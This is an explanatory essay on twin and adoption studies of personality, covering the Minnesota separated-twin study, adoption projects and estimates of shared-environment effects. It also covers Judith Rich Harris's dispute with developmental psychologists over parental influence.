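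The estimate for Positive Emotionality is about three times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance, even though one false positive among fourteen scales would be unsurprising. Other studies of separated twins are a better check, and they found a much smaller effect of the shared environment. In *Neuroticism, extraversion, and related traits in adult twins reared apart* (1988), Nancy Pedersen and colleagues compared 328 pairs of Swedish twins raised apart with 372 pairs raised together. The shared environment accounted for less than 10 percent of the variance. In *Finnish Twins Reared Apart III* (1984), Langinvainio, Kaprio and colleagues put it at 3 percent for extraversion. They also cite a 1962 British study in which identical twins raised apart were more alike in extraversion than those raised together, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.42.

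Growing up in the same home did not clearly make identical twins more alike on the Traditionalism scale, which measures support for traditional moral and family values. One might most expect the home to matter here, because many parents try hard to pass on these values. The twins correlated at 0.50 if they grew up together and 0.53 if they grew up apart.

### The 1990 paper and the value of parenting

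Bouchard, Tellegen and three colleagues published the study's best-known paper, *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990), in *Science*. They attributed about 70 percent of the variance in IQ to genetic differences. For personality, interests and social attitudes, they reported that identical twins raised apart were about as similar as those raised together. On Tellegen's questionnaire, the correlation was 0.50 for twins raised apart and 0.49 for those raised together. On the California Psychological Inventory, the figures were 0.48 and 0.49. The paper drew on the same pool of twins as the 1988 paper, so it does not independently confirm the earlier results.

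The researchers concluded that growing up together makes adult relatives only slightly more alike, and on few traits. In the same paper, they wrote that their evidence, "sensibly construed, does not detract from the value or importance of parenting". The two statements are compatible because the first is only about differences between ordinary homes.

They also thought it plausible that genes affect personality mostly by influencing a child's experiences, as when a strong-willed child makes parents strict. Joseph objects that this counts environmental influences as genetic. It does, but only those the child would meet in either home. Effects of being raised by one set of parents rather than another would still make separated twins differ.

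### How far apart were they?

Joseph mainly objects that "reared apart" is a misnomer. He went through the case histories of 75 identical pairs from three earlier studies. A third of the pairs had been separated at twelve months or later, three-quarters had been in contact while growing up, and in more than half at least one twin had lived with a relative. Bouchard's team published averages but no case histories. On average, the identical twins in the 1990 paper had spent five months together before separation, 30 years apart before they first met again, and 112 weeks in contact by the time of testing, ranging from 1 to 1,233 weeks. Much of that contact presumably came after they met again as adults.

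Late separation, contact and similar placements can all be represented by s, which measures how alike the separated twins' upbringings were, from 0 for unrelated homes to 1 for a single home. The correlation for twins raised apart becomes A + D + sC, and the gap shrinks to (1 − s)C. If s is 0.3 and C is 0.10, the gap is 0.07. For a C of 0.20 to produce the gap of 0.035 that Tellegen and colleagues found, s would have to be above 0.8. Such similar upbringings are hard to believe for pairs who mostly parted in infancy and met again in their thirties.

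In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Bouchard (2023) replies that he never claimed to study twins who had had no contact. He argues that the variation in contact is useful because researchers can test whether contact matters. Another critic, Susan Farber, had sorted the pairs in the older studies by how separated they were. Bouchard calculated an IQ correlation of 0.76 for her 39 most separated pairs, compared with 0.75 for all 82.

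For personality, the Finnish data are the most direct check on whether the years together before separation made twins alike. If they had, identical twins who parted by age five should have been less similar than the whole sample, which included separations up to age ten. The early-separated twins correlated at 0.40 for extraversion and 0.34 for neuroticism, compared with 0.38 and 0.25 in the whole sample, but there were only 18 early-separated pairs.

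Placing twins in similar homes matters only if the homes match on something that affects the trait. Bouchard says his team tested nine features of the adoptive homes and found some matching, but not enough to affect the IQ correlation. Pedersen and colleagues found some evidence of selective placement for neuroticism. Neither result rules out a match on something nobody measured, such as the parents' warmth.

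Joseph also lists influences that separated twins share without sharing a home, including their age, sex, looks and national culture. In *Separated twins and the genetics of personality differences* (2001), he proposed comparing separated twins with pairs of unrelated strangers matched on all of these. Such influences could inflate estimates of heritability, but they have little effect on estimates of the home's influence. Twins raised together share them too, so subtracting the correlation for twins raised apart from the correlation for twins raised together cancels them out.

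### How the pairs were found

Most of the Minnesota twins volunteered after seeing the study in the media. If twins who felt strikingly alike were more likely to come forward, the correlation for separated twins would be too high and the gap too small. Bouchard planned to use the separated fraternal twins as a check. They volunteered in the same way, so the same bias should have raised their correlation too. On Tellegen's basic scales, their correlation averaged only 0.20, close to the 0.22 for fraternal twins raised together. This is reassuring if the bias was no stronger among identical twins.

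The comparison with fraternal twins gave weaker results for IQ. The 1990 paper left out the fraternal twins' results, and Joseph accuses the researchers of suppressing them. Correlations that appeared after the study ended were 0.62 for identical and 0.50 for fraternal twins raised apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Joseph concludes that the study found no evidence that IQ is heritable. Bouchard defends the omission by saying that the sample of fraternal twins was still too small in 1990, but Joseph points out that Bouchard's team published personality results from a similar number of fraternal pairs. That is a fair criticism of the IQ paper, but it does not apply to the personality study, which reported all four groups and found that separated identical twins were more alike than separated fraternal twins on ten of the eleven basic scales.

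Reanalyses in the 2020s have also focused on IQ. Joseph (2023), in *The 1990 “Minnesota Study of Twins Reared-Apart” IQ Study*, asked whether the *Science* paper should be retracted. Jared Horvath and Katie Fabricant linked IQ differences between separated twins to schooling, according to PsyPost's *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling*. Twins with similar educations were nearly as alike in IQ as twins raised together, while those with very different educations could differ as much as strangers.

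### Access to the raw data

Bouchard turned down several critics who asked to see the data, and told a journalist he wouldn't let one of them, the psychologist Leon Kamin, "anywhere near" the material. He says the university required him to promise the twins confidentiality, and that some of them would be easy to identify even now. A pair of twins in a 1937 study had sued the researchers for revealing their IQ scores.

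Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish the twins' life histories, but a weaker one for refusing to show critics the data, since Joseph reports that trusted colleagues did get access. The published averages suggest that the Minnesota twins were separated earlier than those in the older studies, though Joseph argues that without the data we must assume they were no more separated. Because of the refusals, outsiders can't check whether the pairs with the most contact had the most similar personalities.

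### What small samples can show

A correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12 for the 44 pairs of identical twins raised apart and 0.05 for the 217 pairs raised together. The difference between the two correlations has a standard error of about 0.13, so its 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.25 either way. On any single scale, the correlations could therefore be equal in both groups even if the home accounted for a fifth of the variance. Including the fraternal twins reduces the uncertainty somewhat, and Tellegen and colleagues report standard errors of 0.07 to 0.12 for their estimates of the shared environment's effect.

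Averaging over the eleven basic scales helps more. If their errors were independent, the interval for the average gap of 0.035 would run from about −0.04 to 0.11. If the separated twins' upbringings were also somewhat alike, with s at 0.3, the upper limit on C would rise to about 0.16. The Minnesota data therefore rule out the home accounting for a third or half of the variance in personality generally, but they are too imprecise to distinguish an effect of zero from one of 10 percent.

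The effect on one trait can also be larger than the average across traits. In *Genetic and Environmental Effects on Openness to Experience, Agreeableness, and Conscientiousness*, Bergeman, Chipuer and colleagues (1993) studied 552 pairs from the Swedish twin registry, which did not depend on volunteers answering media appeals.

| Trait | Identical, together | Identical, apart | Fraternal, together | Fraternal, apart |
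|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

For agreeableness, the gap is 0.26 among both identical and fraternal twins, as we would expect if the home made children alike regardless of their genes. The researchers estimated that the shared environment accounted for 21 percent of the variance and genes for only 12 percent. The twins were 59 years old on average, so this would be a lasting effect. Falconer's formulas, applied only to the twins raised together, would have put the shared environment's share at 5 percent.

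Identical twins raised together were much more alike in conscientiousness than those raised apart, but fraternal twins showed almost no such difference. An ordinary effect of the home would appear in both. Bergeman and colleagues suggest that the equal-environments assumption may have failed here, so that growing up together made identical twins, but not fraternal twins, more alike.

The agreeableness result deserves some weight because teachers' ratings of adolescents also showed an effect of the home on that trait. But the Swedish questionnaire had only ten items on agreeableness, and answers to them did not correlate well with one another. In Minnesota, the closest scale to agreeableness was Aggression, reverse-scored, and identical twins raised apart were slightly more alike on it than those raised together.

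Measuring the effect on a single trait to within 5 percentage points would take more than 1,700 identical pairs raised apart and as many raised together. Bouchard's team found 81 separated pairs in two decades. Joseph thinks changes in adoption practice have probably made it impossible to find enough separated twins for even one more study.

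## Adopted children and their adoptive families

Adoptive families are much easier to find than separated twins. The correlation between adoptive siblings also estimates C directly. Non-additive genetic effects can't mask C, and nobody treats the children alike because they are twins.

A textbook from Macmillan Learning (2024) presents the result to students as an established fact, calling it "the stunning finding from studies of hundreds of adoptive families". The classic data on personality come from Texas, Minnesota and Colorado.

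### The adoption projects

The Texas Adoption Project recruited 300 families who had adopted through a church-related home for unmarried mothers. In *Personality Resemblance in Adoptive Families*, Loehlin, Horn and Willerman (1981) reported on 469 adopted children and 167 biological children of the same parents. The adopted children joined their families within days of birth. Parents and children aged eight and over filled in versions of a questionnaire by the psychologist Raymond Cattell, and one parent, usually the mother, also rated all the children. Only about 2 percent of the adopted children were 15 or older.

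The median correlation was between 0.04 and 0.05 for adoptive siblings, and 0.06 for adopted children and their adoptive parents. Loehlin and colleagues compared these figures with two Minnesota studies by Sandra Scarr's group, which had found average correlations of 0.01 and 0.07 for adoptive siblings, and 0.05 and 0.04 for adoptive parents and children.

The Colorado Adoption Project followed 245 adopted children from birth. Plomin and colleagues published its personality results in 1998, and Joseph (2013) examined them in detail in *The Lost Study*. The children moved in with their adoptive parents at an average age of 29 days and took a personality test every year from age 9 to 16. At 16, the 240 still taking part filled in the same questionnaire on emotionality, activity, sociability and impulsivity that both sets of parents had completed around the time of the birth.

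| Pair | Texas | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Adoptive parent and adopted child | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Birth parent and child adopted by others | 0.07 to 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Parent and biological child raised at home | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The Colorado researchers wrote that, on the face of it, neither nature nor nurture seemed to matter much. They attributed the missing genetic resemblance to non-additive effects. Joseph thinks they should have concluded that the twin studies were wrong, and complains that textbooks rarely mention the 0.01 correlation with birth parents. Their dispute is about genes and doesn't affect the correlation with adoptive parents, which was only 0.03.

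The low correlations in the last row of the table are a reason for caution. Parents and the biological children they raised share both genes and a home, but their scores correlated at only about half the 0.13 to 0.14 found in the pooled family data. The tests or the children's ages probably lowered every correlation in these two projects, including those for adoptive families.

### Parents who shape children unlike themselves

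Joseph also argues that a child's resemblance to a parent doesn't measure the parent's influence. He cites the psychologist Lois Hoffman, who pointed out that a dependent child is more likely to have an overprotective parent than a dependent parent. A calm parent could likewise make a child anxious by describing the world as frightening. The correlation between parent and child would then be zero even though the parent had a large effect.

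This is a good objection to the parent-child figures, but it doesn't apply to the sibling figures. If overprotective parents make children dependent, two adopted children with the same overprotective mother should both be dependent, and so resemble each other in this respect, whatever the mother's own personality. Her parenting could affect them and still leave a sibling correlation near zero only if it made one child dependent and left the other unaffected, or pushed the two in opposite directions. That may well happen, but behavioral geneticists would count it as nonshared environment.

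Loehlin and colleagues had also tested the idea on parents and children. They checked whether any combination of a parent's traits predicted each trait in the child, instead of comparing extraversion with extraversion. In more than 400 pairs of adoptive parents and children, the typical combination explained 1 percent of the variance. The highest figure was 5 percent, for mothers' traits and children's dominance. But personality tests don't measure how parents bring up their children, so this is a weaker answer to Hoffman than the sibling correlations.

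### Weak tests and mixed pairs

The Texas tests were short, and two versions of the same scale typically correlated at only 0.4 to 0.5 in children and 0.5 to 0.6 in adults. Loehlin and colleagues estimated that this unreliability may have halved the correlations between family members, so better tests might have shown a C of around 0.10.

The parents' ratings had a different fault. They made siblings look consistently less alike than strangers. Parents rated both children on one form and seem to have exaggerated the contrast between them. In families with only one child, where no such contrast was possible, the typical correlation between the child's ratings and the adoptive parents' test scores was 0.12, compared with 0.06 in the whole sample.

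The researchers then kept only the children whose questionnaire and ratings agreed, about 55 percent of those who had both. The typical correlation rose to 0.14 with adoptive parents and 0.19 with biological parents. Most of the resemblance in emotional stability seemed to come from the shared home, while genes seemed to matter more for extraversion.

Adoptive siblings of the same sex were also more alike, with a median correlation of 0.17, compared with about −0.02 for a brother and sister. Perhaps parents raise sons and daughters differently, so that sharing a home makes siblings more alike only if they are the same sex. Most of the Texas pairs were a boy and a girl, because couples usually wanted one of each, and this would have lowered the overall figure. However, the same-sex result comes from only a few dozen pairs, and twin studies, which mostly compare twins of the same sex, should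 have detected the effect if it were large.

Loehlin and colleagues concluded that there was evidence for "at least a small effect of common environment on personality". This is a fair reading of their data, though less striking than the textbook version.

### Twins and adoptees in one model

The correlation between adoptive siblings equals C, which gives researchers the third equation they need to separate A, D and C. Twin correlations of 0.50 and 0.20 alone are compatible with any value of C from 0 to 0.10. If adoptive siblings from the same population correlate at 0.05, then C must be 0.05, A 0.15 and D 0.30.

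Matteson, McGue and Iacono (2013), in *Shared environmental influences on personality*, modeled adolescent twins and adoptees together, using the same questionnaire Tellegen had used with the separated twins. They found a significant effect of the shared environment on four scales.

| Scale | What a high scorer is like | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionalism | supports traditional moral and family values | 26% |
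| Absorption | easily gets lost in sights, sounds and daydreams | 15% |
| Harm Avoidance | prefers safe activities to exciting ones | 14% |
| Alienation | feels mistreated and unlucky | 10% |

They reported no significant effect on the questionnaire's other basic scales, which cover well-being, social potency (a taste for leading and persuading), achievement, social closeness, stress reaction, aggression and control. The result for social closeness is surprising, because it was one of the two scales on which the shared home had mattered for adults in the Minnesota twin study.

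Twin and adoption studies have different weaknesses, some of which push the estimate of C in opposite directions. Matteson and colleagues therefore tested whether the two kinds of family needed different estimates. In most cases, a model that gave twins and adoptees the same values fitted no worse than one that let the values differ. This makes it less likely that the four effects come from a flaw in one method, although this kind of test can miss moderate differences.

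An average near zero can hide larger effects on individual traits. If shared environment explained none of the variance in the other seven scales, the average over all eleven would be only 6 percent, close to the 7 percent that Tellegen and colleagues found in adults, even though shared environment explains a quarter of the variance in Traditionalism. For most of the scales closest to extraversion, neuroticism and agreeableness, "near zero" is still accurate. Three years later, Matteson (2016), in *The Search is On for Missing Heritability*, still described the environmental influences relevant to personality as almost exclusively those unique to each person.

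Studies of adolescents can't show whether the effects last. Teenagers who live with traditional parents may agree with them but change their minds after leaving home. In the Minnesota study, adult twins raised together were no more alike in Traditionalism than those raised apart. With only 44 pairs raised apart, that comparison could have missed an effect of 10 or 20 percent. The effect probably falls from 26 percent by adulthood, but how far is uncertain.

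### Selective placement

This reasoning assumes that adoption agencies assign children to homes more or less at random, and they usually don't. Agencies have often tried to match children with adoptive parents, for instance by placing the children of educated mothers with educated couples. This is called selective placement. If an agency matched on sociability, adopted children would resemble their adoptive parents partly because of their genes, and so would two children in the same home resemble each other, which would make the estimate of C too high.

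The error from selective placement must be small for personality. Selective placement can make children resemble their adoptive parents only to the extent that they resemble their birth parents, and those correlations were 0.17 at most. Even a correlation of 0.2 between birth parents and adoptive parents, which would be high for a trait that agencies don't test, would add only about 0.2 × 0.17, or 0.03, to the correlation between adoptive parents and children. Selective placement is a more serious problem for IQ and education, which agencies can judge more easily and which birth parents pass on more strongly.

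### Restricted range

Adoption agencies screen couples through paperwork and home visits, and turn some away. Adoptive fathers studied in Texas averaged 1.3 standard deviations above other men in the state in education. *Association between the childhood rearing environment and general and specific psychopathology factors* reports that in a Swedish sample of high-risk families, 43 percent of birth parents had a criminal record, compared with about 6 percent of adoptive parents. If nearly all adoptive homes are good, researchers can't learn much from them about the effect of bad ones.

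The psychologist Mike Stoolmiller developed this argument most fully in *Implications of the restricted range of family environments for estimates of heritability* (1999), where he estimated that adoptive homes had 67 percent less variance than homes in general. Variance would fall by about as much if only the better half of all homes could adopt, since keeping only the upper half of a normal distribution removes 64 percent of its variance.

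The effect on C is easy to work out. Let k be the fraction of the variance between homes that remains among adoptive families, and suppose nothing else changes. The correlation between adoptive siblings is then

r = kC / (kC + 1 − C),

and solving for the true value gives

C = r / (k + r(1 − k)).

With k at 0.33, a true C of 0.50 would produce a sibling correlation of 0.25, and a true C of 0.25 would produce one of 0.10. Stoolmiller likewise found that such a restriction would shrink estimates of explained variance by a factor of 2 to 2.5. For the small correlations typical of personality, the factor is closer to 3, so a correlation of 0.05 would imply a C of 0.14. A correlation of zero would stay zero under any restriction.

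Stoolmiller had no direct measurement of how narrow the range of adoptive homes was, so he compared adoptive families' scores with those published in test manuals and other studies. In the Colorado project, for example, scores on a standard measure of the home had only about 30 percent of the variance reported in the manual. *Correcting estimates of shared environmental variance for range restriction in adoption studies*, from a year earlier, instead inferred the restriction from the pattern of siblings' scores. Applied to Texas data, its model put the cutoff at about the 63rd percentile, as if only the best 37 percent of homes had adopted. In simulations the model worked well when the shared environment was large or the restriction severe, but for personality the shared environment seems to be small.

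Loehlin and Horn (2000), in *Stoolmiller on restriction of range in adoption studies*, replied on behalf of the Texas project. They pointed out that "family quality" in this model is an inferred dimension, and described limitations of the approach. The project's own personality data also fit badly with a simple cutoff. The adoptive parents scored about a standard deviation above the norm on Cattell's scale for self-control, so they were clearly a select group. But a cutoff at the middle would have reduced the spread of their scores from 2.0 to about 1.2, and the spread was in fact 2.0. On most of the other scales, the parents also varied about as much as people in general. However, parents with a normal range of personalities might still provide an unusually narrow range of homes.

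### A direct test in Minnesota

McGue, Keyes and colleagues (2007), in *The Environments of Adopted and Non-adopted Youth*, measured the restriction directly. They recruited 409 adoptive families and, in similar ways, 208 other families, each with two siblings who were mostly adolescents. The adopted children had all joined their families before age two, at an average age of 4.7 months. The researchers interviewed the parents about mental illness, drug use and antisocial behavior, and recorded their education and occupations. The adolescents described their friends and their relationships with their parents and siblings.

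Adoptive families had 41 percent less variance in the parents' antisocial behavior and substance problems, and 18 percent less in socioeconomic status. There was little sign of reduced variance in parents' depression, the adolescents' exposure to bad company, or the family climate, including conflict and warmth. The climate result is the most relevant to personality, because most people have warmth and conflict in mind when they say that parents shape a child's character.

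The formula above shows how much these figures matter. The last column assumes an adoptive-sibling correlation of 0.05.

| Source of the restriction figure | Variance remaining (k) | Implied C |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| McGue and colleagues, socioeconomic status | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| McGue and colleagues, parents' antisocial behavior and substance problems | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Stoolmiller | 0.33 | 0.14 |

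McGue and colleagues also tested whether the restriction had lowered the correlations between adoptive siblings, and found no effect for delinquency, drug use or IQ. They chose these outcomes because earlier studies had found shared-environment effects on them, which restriction could have masked. They didn't test personality. Their comparison families had also agreed to spend about five hours in a laboratory, so they probably included few of the most troubled homes. The study is good evidence that adoptive homes are nearly as varied as ordinary homes whose members volunteer for research, but it doesn't cover homes that neither agencies nor researchers reach.

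### Better homes and similar siblings

Stoolmiller started from the paradox that correlations between adoptive siblings suggest the home matters little, while comparisons of adopted children with those who were not adopted suggest it matters a good deal. The recent Swedish study *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations* made the second kind of comparison, between adopted people and their full siblings who had stayed with the birth parents. The adopted siblings had about a third lower risk of a criminal conviction and a 30 percent lower risk of a psychiatric diagnosis. They also went further in education and scored higher on intelligence and on non-cognitive skills, which include traits such as persistence and emotional stability.

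The two kinds of result are compatible because one concerns the average level of an outcome and the other concerns how much children raised together resemble each other. If every adoptive home reduced a child's risk of crime by the same large amount, adopted children would do much better than the siblings they left behind. But two children in one adoptive home would be no more alike than two from different adoptive homes, so C would be zero. Moving a child out of a troubled home can therefore have a large effect even if the choice among good homes has a small one. Comparing adopted children with the siblings who stayed isn't a perfect experiment, since parents may have had reasons for giving up one child and keeping another.

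### Where the home leaves a lasting resemblance

People who grew up together remain alike on some adult outcomes. The economist Bruce Sacerdote studied Korean children whom an agency had placed with American families roughly in the order the families applied, which left little opportunity to match particular children to particular families. When the children were adults, the shared environment accounted for 14 percent of the variance in educational attainment, 35 percent in the selectivity of the college they attended and 33 percent in drinking.

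Twin studies give a higher estimate than adoption studies of the shared environment's effect on education. Amelia Branigan and colleagues pooled twin studies in 2013 and attributed 36 percent of the variance to the shared environment and 40 percent to genes. Part of the gap probably arises because educated people tend to marry each other, so fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variation. If they share ½ + d of it, Falconer's formula for the shared environment gives C + 2dA instead of the true value, C. With A, the genetic share of the variance, at 0.40 and d at 0.10, the estimate is 8 percentage points too high. Restricted range may explain some of the rest by making the adoption estimate too low.

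Shared environment influences party allegiance more than genes do, which is almost the reverse of the pattern for personality. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing analyzed American twin data in 2005 and found that the shared environment accounted for 41 percent of the variance in party identification and genes for 14 percent. Lindon Eaves and colleagues studied Australian twins and their parents and found that family environment also influences religious affiliation much more than genes do.

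How religious people are is distinct from which religion they belong to. Laura Koenig and colleagues asked 273 pairs of male twins, aged 33 on average, how religious they had been while growing up and how religious they were now. The shared environment accounted for 56 percent of the variance in religiousness while growing up and 18 percent in current religiousness, while genes' share rose from 12 to 44 percent. The men were describing their youth from memory, but the drop in the shared environment's share is in the same direction as the apparent fading of the home's effect on Traditionalism.

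Several factors could explain why the home influences these outcomes more than it influences personality. Parents can act on education directly, by paying for college or insisting that a child finish school, and they tend to want it for all their children. They have no comparable way to give a child a calm temperament. A degree earned because of family pressure is also permanent, whereas a shy person's sociability can keep changing with each new job or circle of friends.

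Religious and party affiliation are more like native language, which has a heritability of zero in Byrnes's thought experiment. Children learn a particular language, religion or party from the people around them, and no combination of genes could make a child a Lutheran without some contact with Lutherans. Children can keep their family's affiliation for life, even if they differ widely in how devout or partisan they become.

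## Judith Rich Harris and the dispute over the nurture assumption

The twin and adoption findings became a public controversy in 1998, when Judith Rich Harris, a psychology textbook writer, published *The Nurture Assumption*. She argued that parents have almost no lasting effect on how their children behave outside the home, and that children learn that behavior from other children. The psychologist David Rowe had already made much the same case against parental influence in *The Limits of Family Influence* (1994). The theory about other children was Harris's own, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence against parental influence.

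### From textbooks to a theory

Harvard dismissed Harris from its psychology doctoral program in 1960, in a letter signed by the department's acting chairman, George A. Miller. She never earned a PhD or held a university post. For years she wrote textbooks on child development, which taught students that parents shape their children's personalities. In *When life hands you a lemon, just bite in*, an interview with Workman (2016), she recalled realizing that studies controlling for heredity found little or no effect of the home. Genes explained only about half of the variation in personality, so she looked outside the home for the causes of the rest.

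Harris published her theory in *Psychological Review* in 1995. The article won an American Psychological Association prize named after George A. Miller. But the developmental psychologists she most wanted to reach ignored it, so she wrote a book for the general public.

Within weeks *The Nurture Assumption* was on the covers of *Time* and *Newsweek*. In *Child Experts Doubt Theory Behind Book Questioning Parents' Influence*, Jacobson (1998) reported that Laurence Steinberg, a psychologist who studies adolescents, called Harris's work overstated and wrong. John Bruer, the head of a foundation that funds cognitive science, welcomed the book, partly because it might relieve parents of unnecessary stress.

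In *Don't Blame Your Parents*, her speech accepting the prize, Harris (1998) complained that psychologists used "nurture" as a synonym for "environment", and so assumed without testing it that parents are the most important part of a child's environment. She said that parents have no long-term effects on personality, intelligence or mental health.

Two years later she made a more cautious claim that is much easier to defend than the one in her speech. In *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments*, a reply to a critical review by the psychologist Deborah Vandell, Harris (2000) asked researchers to assume that parents have no effect until solid evidence shows one. She admitted that nobody can prove an effect of exactly zero, and summed up the case for lasting parental influence as "not proved".

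Neither version implies that children can do without parents. Harris thought babies need a close attachment to someone, but did not think its quality affects their later personality. Maccoby (2000), in *Parenting and Its Effects on Children*, a critical review by a leading developmental psychologist, points out that in her book Harris also accepts that parents have some influence over religion, food preferences, skills and choice of profession.

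### Why children resemble their parents

Developmental psychologists had hundreds of studies in which good parenting correlated with well-adjusted children, but Harris thought almost all of them were uninformative. She gave Workman the example of a study that found that teenagers who often eat dinner with their families stay out of trouble. The dinners may protect them, but conscientious parents may also pass on genes for conscientiousness, parents may prefer eating with well-behaved teenagers, and teenagers who are misbehaving may avoid family dinners.

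How a study measures behavior can also create a correlation. Alison Pike and colleagues asked both parents and adolescents about the parents' hostile behavior and the adolescents' antisocial behavior. Each person's answers on the two subjects correlated, but the parents' answers on one hardly correlated with the adolescents' answers on the other. A study that questions only adolescents may therefore be measuring how gloomy or cheerful their answers are in general.

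Neighborhoods are another source of misleading correlations. African American parents use physical punishment more than European American parents on average, and African American children in poor neighborhoods tend to be more aggressive, but those in mostly white, middle-class neighborhoods are not significantly more aggressive than white children. Researchers who pool the families without recording where each family lives could wrongly blame the punishment for the aggression.

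As evidence of genetic influence, Harris cited a study by David Reiss and colleagues of 720 pairs of adolescent siblings, from identical twins to stepsiblings. Genetic differences accounted for nearly all of the correlations between how parents behaved and how the adolescents turned out. Maccoby objects that parents treated stepsiblings, the least related pairs, most differently from each other, so the study could not cleanly separate the effects of genes from those of parenting.

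The developmental psychologist Jerome Kagan defended the traditional view in an exchange of letters with Harris that the online magazine *Slate* published as *The Nature of Nurture* (Harris and Kagan, 1998). He pointed out that her case also rested on correlations, though low ones, and cited a study of more than 1,000 three-year-olds in which family differences mattered far more than the kind of day care. Harris replied that the study did not control for heredity. She added that a correlation can have many causes, whereas finding no correlation is informative. That is mostly right, although opposite effects on different children can cancel out and leave no correlation.

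Maccoby replied that the correlations had become stronger. Older studies often relied on a single interview or questionnaire. Newer ones combined reports from parents, children and teachers with direct observation, and in these, parenting typically accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variance in how children were doing. In one study, the coefficient linking mothers' "authoritative" parenting, which is both responsive and firm, to adolescents' social responsibility was 0.76. But better measurement would strengthen these correlations whatever their cause, even if genes produced them.

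Another reply came from Collins, Maccoby, Steinberg and colleagues (2000) in *Contemporary Research on Parenting*, with Kagan as the journal's editor for the article. They put more weight on studies that follow children over time and control for their earlier behavior. They argued that this also removes the effect of genes, because genes would already have influenced the earlier behavior. Harris made the good point that genes can take effect late, as when a man is blond at 5, brown-haired at 25 and bald at 75.

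Adoption studies offer the critics better evidence, because adoptive parents don't pass on their genes. Thomas O'Connor and colleagues found that adopted children with a genetic risk of antisocial behavior provoked harsher treatment from their adoptive parents, as Harris would expect. But this explained less than half of the link between harsh parenting and the children's behavior problems. The rest may be an effect of the parents, or it may come from difficult behavior that the measure of genetic risk didn't capture.

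### Siblings who share a home

Harris also relied on twin and adoption studies, which found that sharing a home makes siblings barely more alike in personality. She regarded this as direct evidence against parental influence. It is stronger than her criticism of other people's correlations, which could only show that an effect of parenting was unproven.

Maccoby objects that such studies measure differences among children and can miss an influence that changes all of them in the same direction. For instance, smoking rates among American women rose substantially over several decades, while the heritability of smoking stayed about the same. Changes in how a whole generation raises its children could likewise affect all of them without changing heritability estimates.

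Harris used the history of parenting to argue the opposite. In *Do Parents Matter?* (Lehrer, 2009), an interview, she said that parents now hit their children much less, and praised and hugged them much more, than when she was a child in the 1940s. Yet adults, she said, were no less aggressive than their grandparents, and no happier or more self-confident. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects gentler parenting to produce gentler adults, but it is weak evidence because schools, incomes and much else changed over the same decades and could have hidden an effect of parenting.

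The clearest evidence that homes can raise or lower a group's average concerns intelligence. Collins and colleagues describe a French study of 20 children from poor families who grew up with upper-middle-class adoptive parents. Their IQs averaged 14 points higher than those of their siblings and half-siblings who had stayed with their mothers. Kagan thought family practices must be responsible. Harris accepted that social class affects IQ, but pointed out that richer parents also live in richer neighborhoods and send their children to different schools. The study can't separate the effects of home, neighborhood, and school, and it didn't measure personality.

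The critics also argued that the same home may affect children differently depending on their genes. Collins and colleagues cite Swedish research on adopted children whose birth parents had criminal records. Twelve percent of the adoptees raised in well-functioning homes committed petty crimes as adults, compared with 40 percent of those raised in troubled homes.

Harris replied that troubled homes also tend to be in worse neighborhoods, and that most reported interactions between genes and homes had not held up. When Plomin and colleagues ran hundreds of analyses on their adoption data, they found about as many such interactions as chance would produce. Harris added that interactions can't explain why identical twins raised together differ, since they have the same genes and home.

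Her last point is correct but doesn't fully answer the objection, because twin studies can count such interactions as genetic. The similarity of identical twins raised apart answers it better, though not conclusively.

Later research, including comparisons of siblings' DNA, has mostly supported Harris's claim that growing up in the same home does little to make siblings' personalities more alike. The exceptions are a few specific traits, such as traditionalism in adolescents.

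### Behavior that stays at home

Harris agreed that parents influence their children, but thought the effects are tied to the home. A girl who learns to defer to her older brother doesn't conclude that she must defer to her classmates. Harris considered this idea the most novel part of her theory, and perhaps the most important. It would explain how parents can obviously influence children without much effect on their adult personality, since adults spend most of their lives outside their parents' home.

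In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave children opportunities to lie or cheat at home, in class and on the playground. Honesty in one place was only weakly related to honesty in another. In a later study, researchers watched schoolchildren with their parents and then with other children, and counted how often the schoolchildren were hostile, bossy or uncooperative. The correlation between their behavior in the two settings was 0.19. Harris thought genes could explain even this weak correlation, because a child has the same genes in both settings.

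Harris used the same idea to reconcile two studies of spanking that appeared in a single issue of a medical journal. One asked mothers how their children behaved and found that spanked children became more aggressive over time. The other asked children how often they got into fights at school and found no such tendency overall. Birth order shows a similar pattern. In one study parents rated older siblings as more aggressive than younger ones, but teachers saw almost no difference.

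Training parents is a more rigorous test, because researchers can assign families at random. Harris predicted that such training would improve children's behavior at home but not at school. Both sides claimed support from an experiment in which Marion Forgatch and David DeGarmo trained 153 recently divorced mothers of young boys in better parenting and compared them with 85 who got no training. Collins and colleagues stress that the trained mothers became less coercive than the others, and that the more a mother improved, the more her son's adjustment at school improved.

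Harris pointed out that teachers, who didn't know which mothers had received the training, saw no difference on average between the two groups of boys. She is right about this experiment. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't make the mothers who improved comparable with those who didn't. The mothers who improved most may have had easier sons to begin with, or passed on different genes.

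Other programs showed a similar pattern. Rex Forehand, who had spent years developing parent training, acknowledged with Michelle Wierson that research had failed to show that it changed children's behavior at school. Carolyn Webster-Stratton trained both parents and teachers, and the trained teachers reported that the children behaved better in class. A year later, different teachers saw no difference between these children and a control group, although the children were still behaving better at home.

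The best evidence on the other side came from Philip and Carolyn Cowan, who ran 16 weeks of discussion groups for parents whose children were about to start kindergarten. Collins and colleagues report that children did better at school if their parents' group had emphasized effective parenting than if it had not, and that the advantage lasted to age ten. Harris objected that these results also depended on comparisons within the groups. If the advantage does hold between the randomly assigned groups, parenting can affect how children do at school, but that is not evidence that it affects adult personality.

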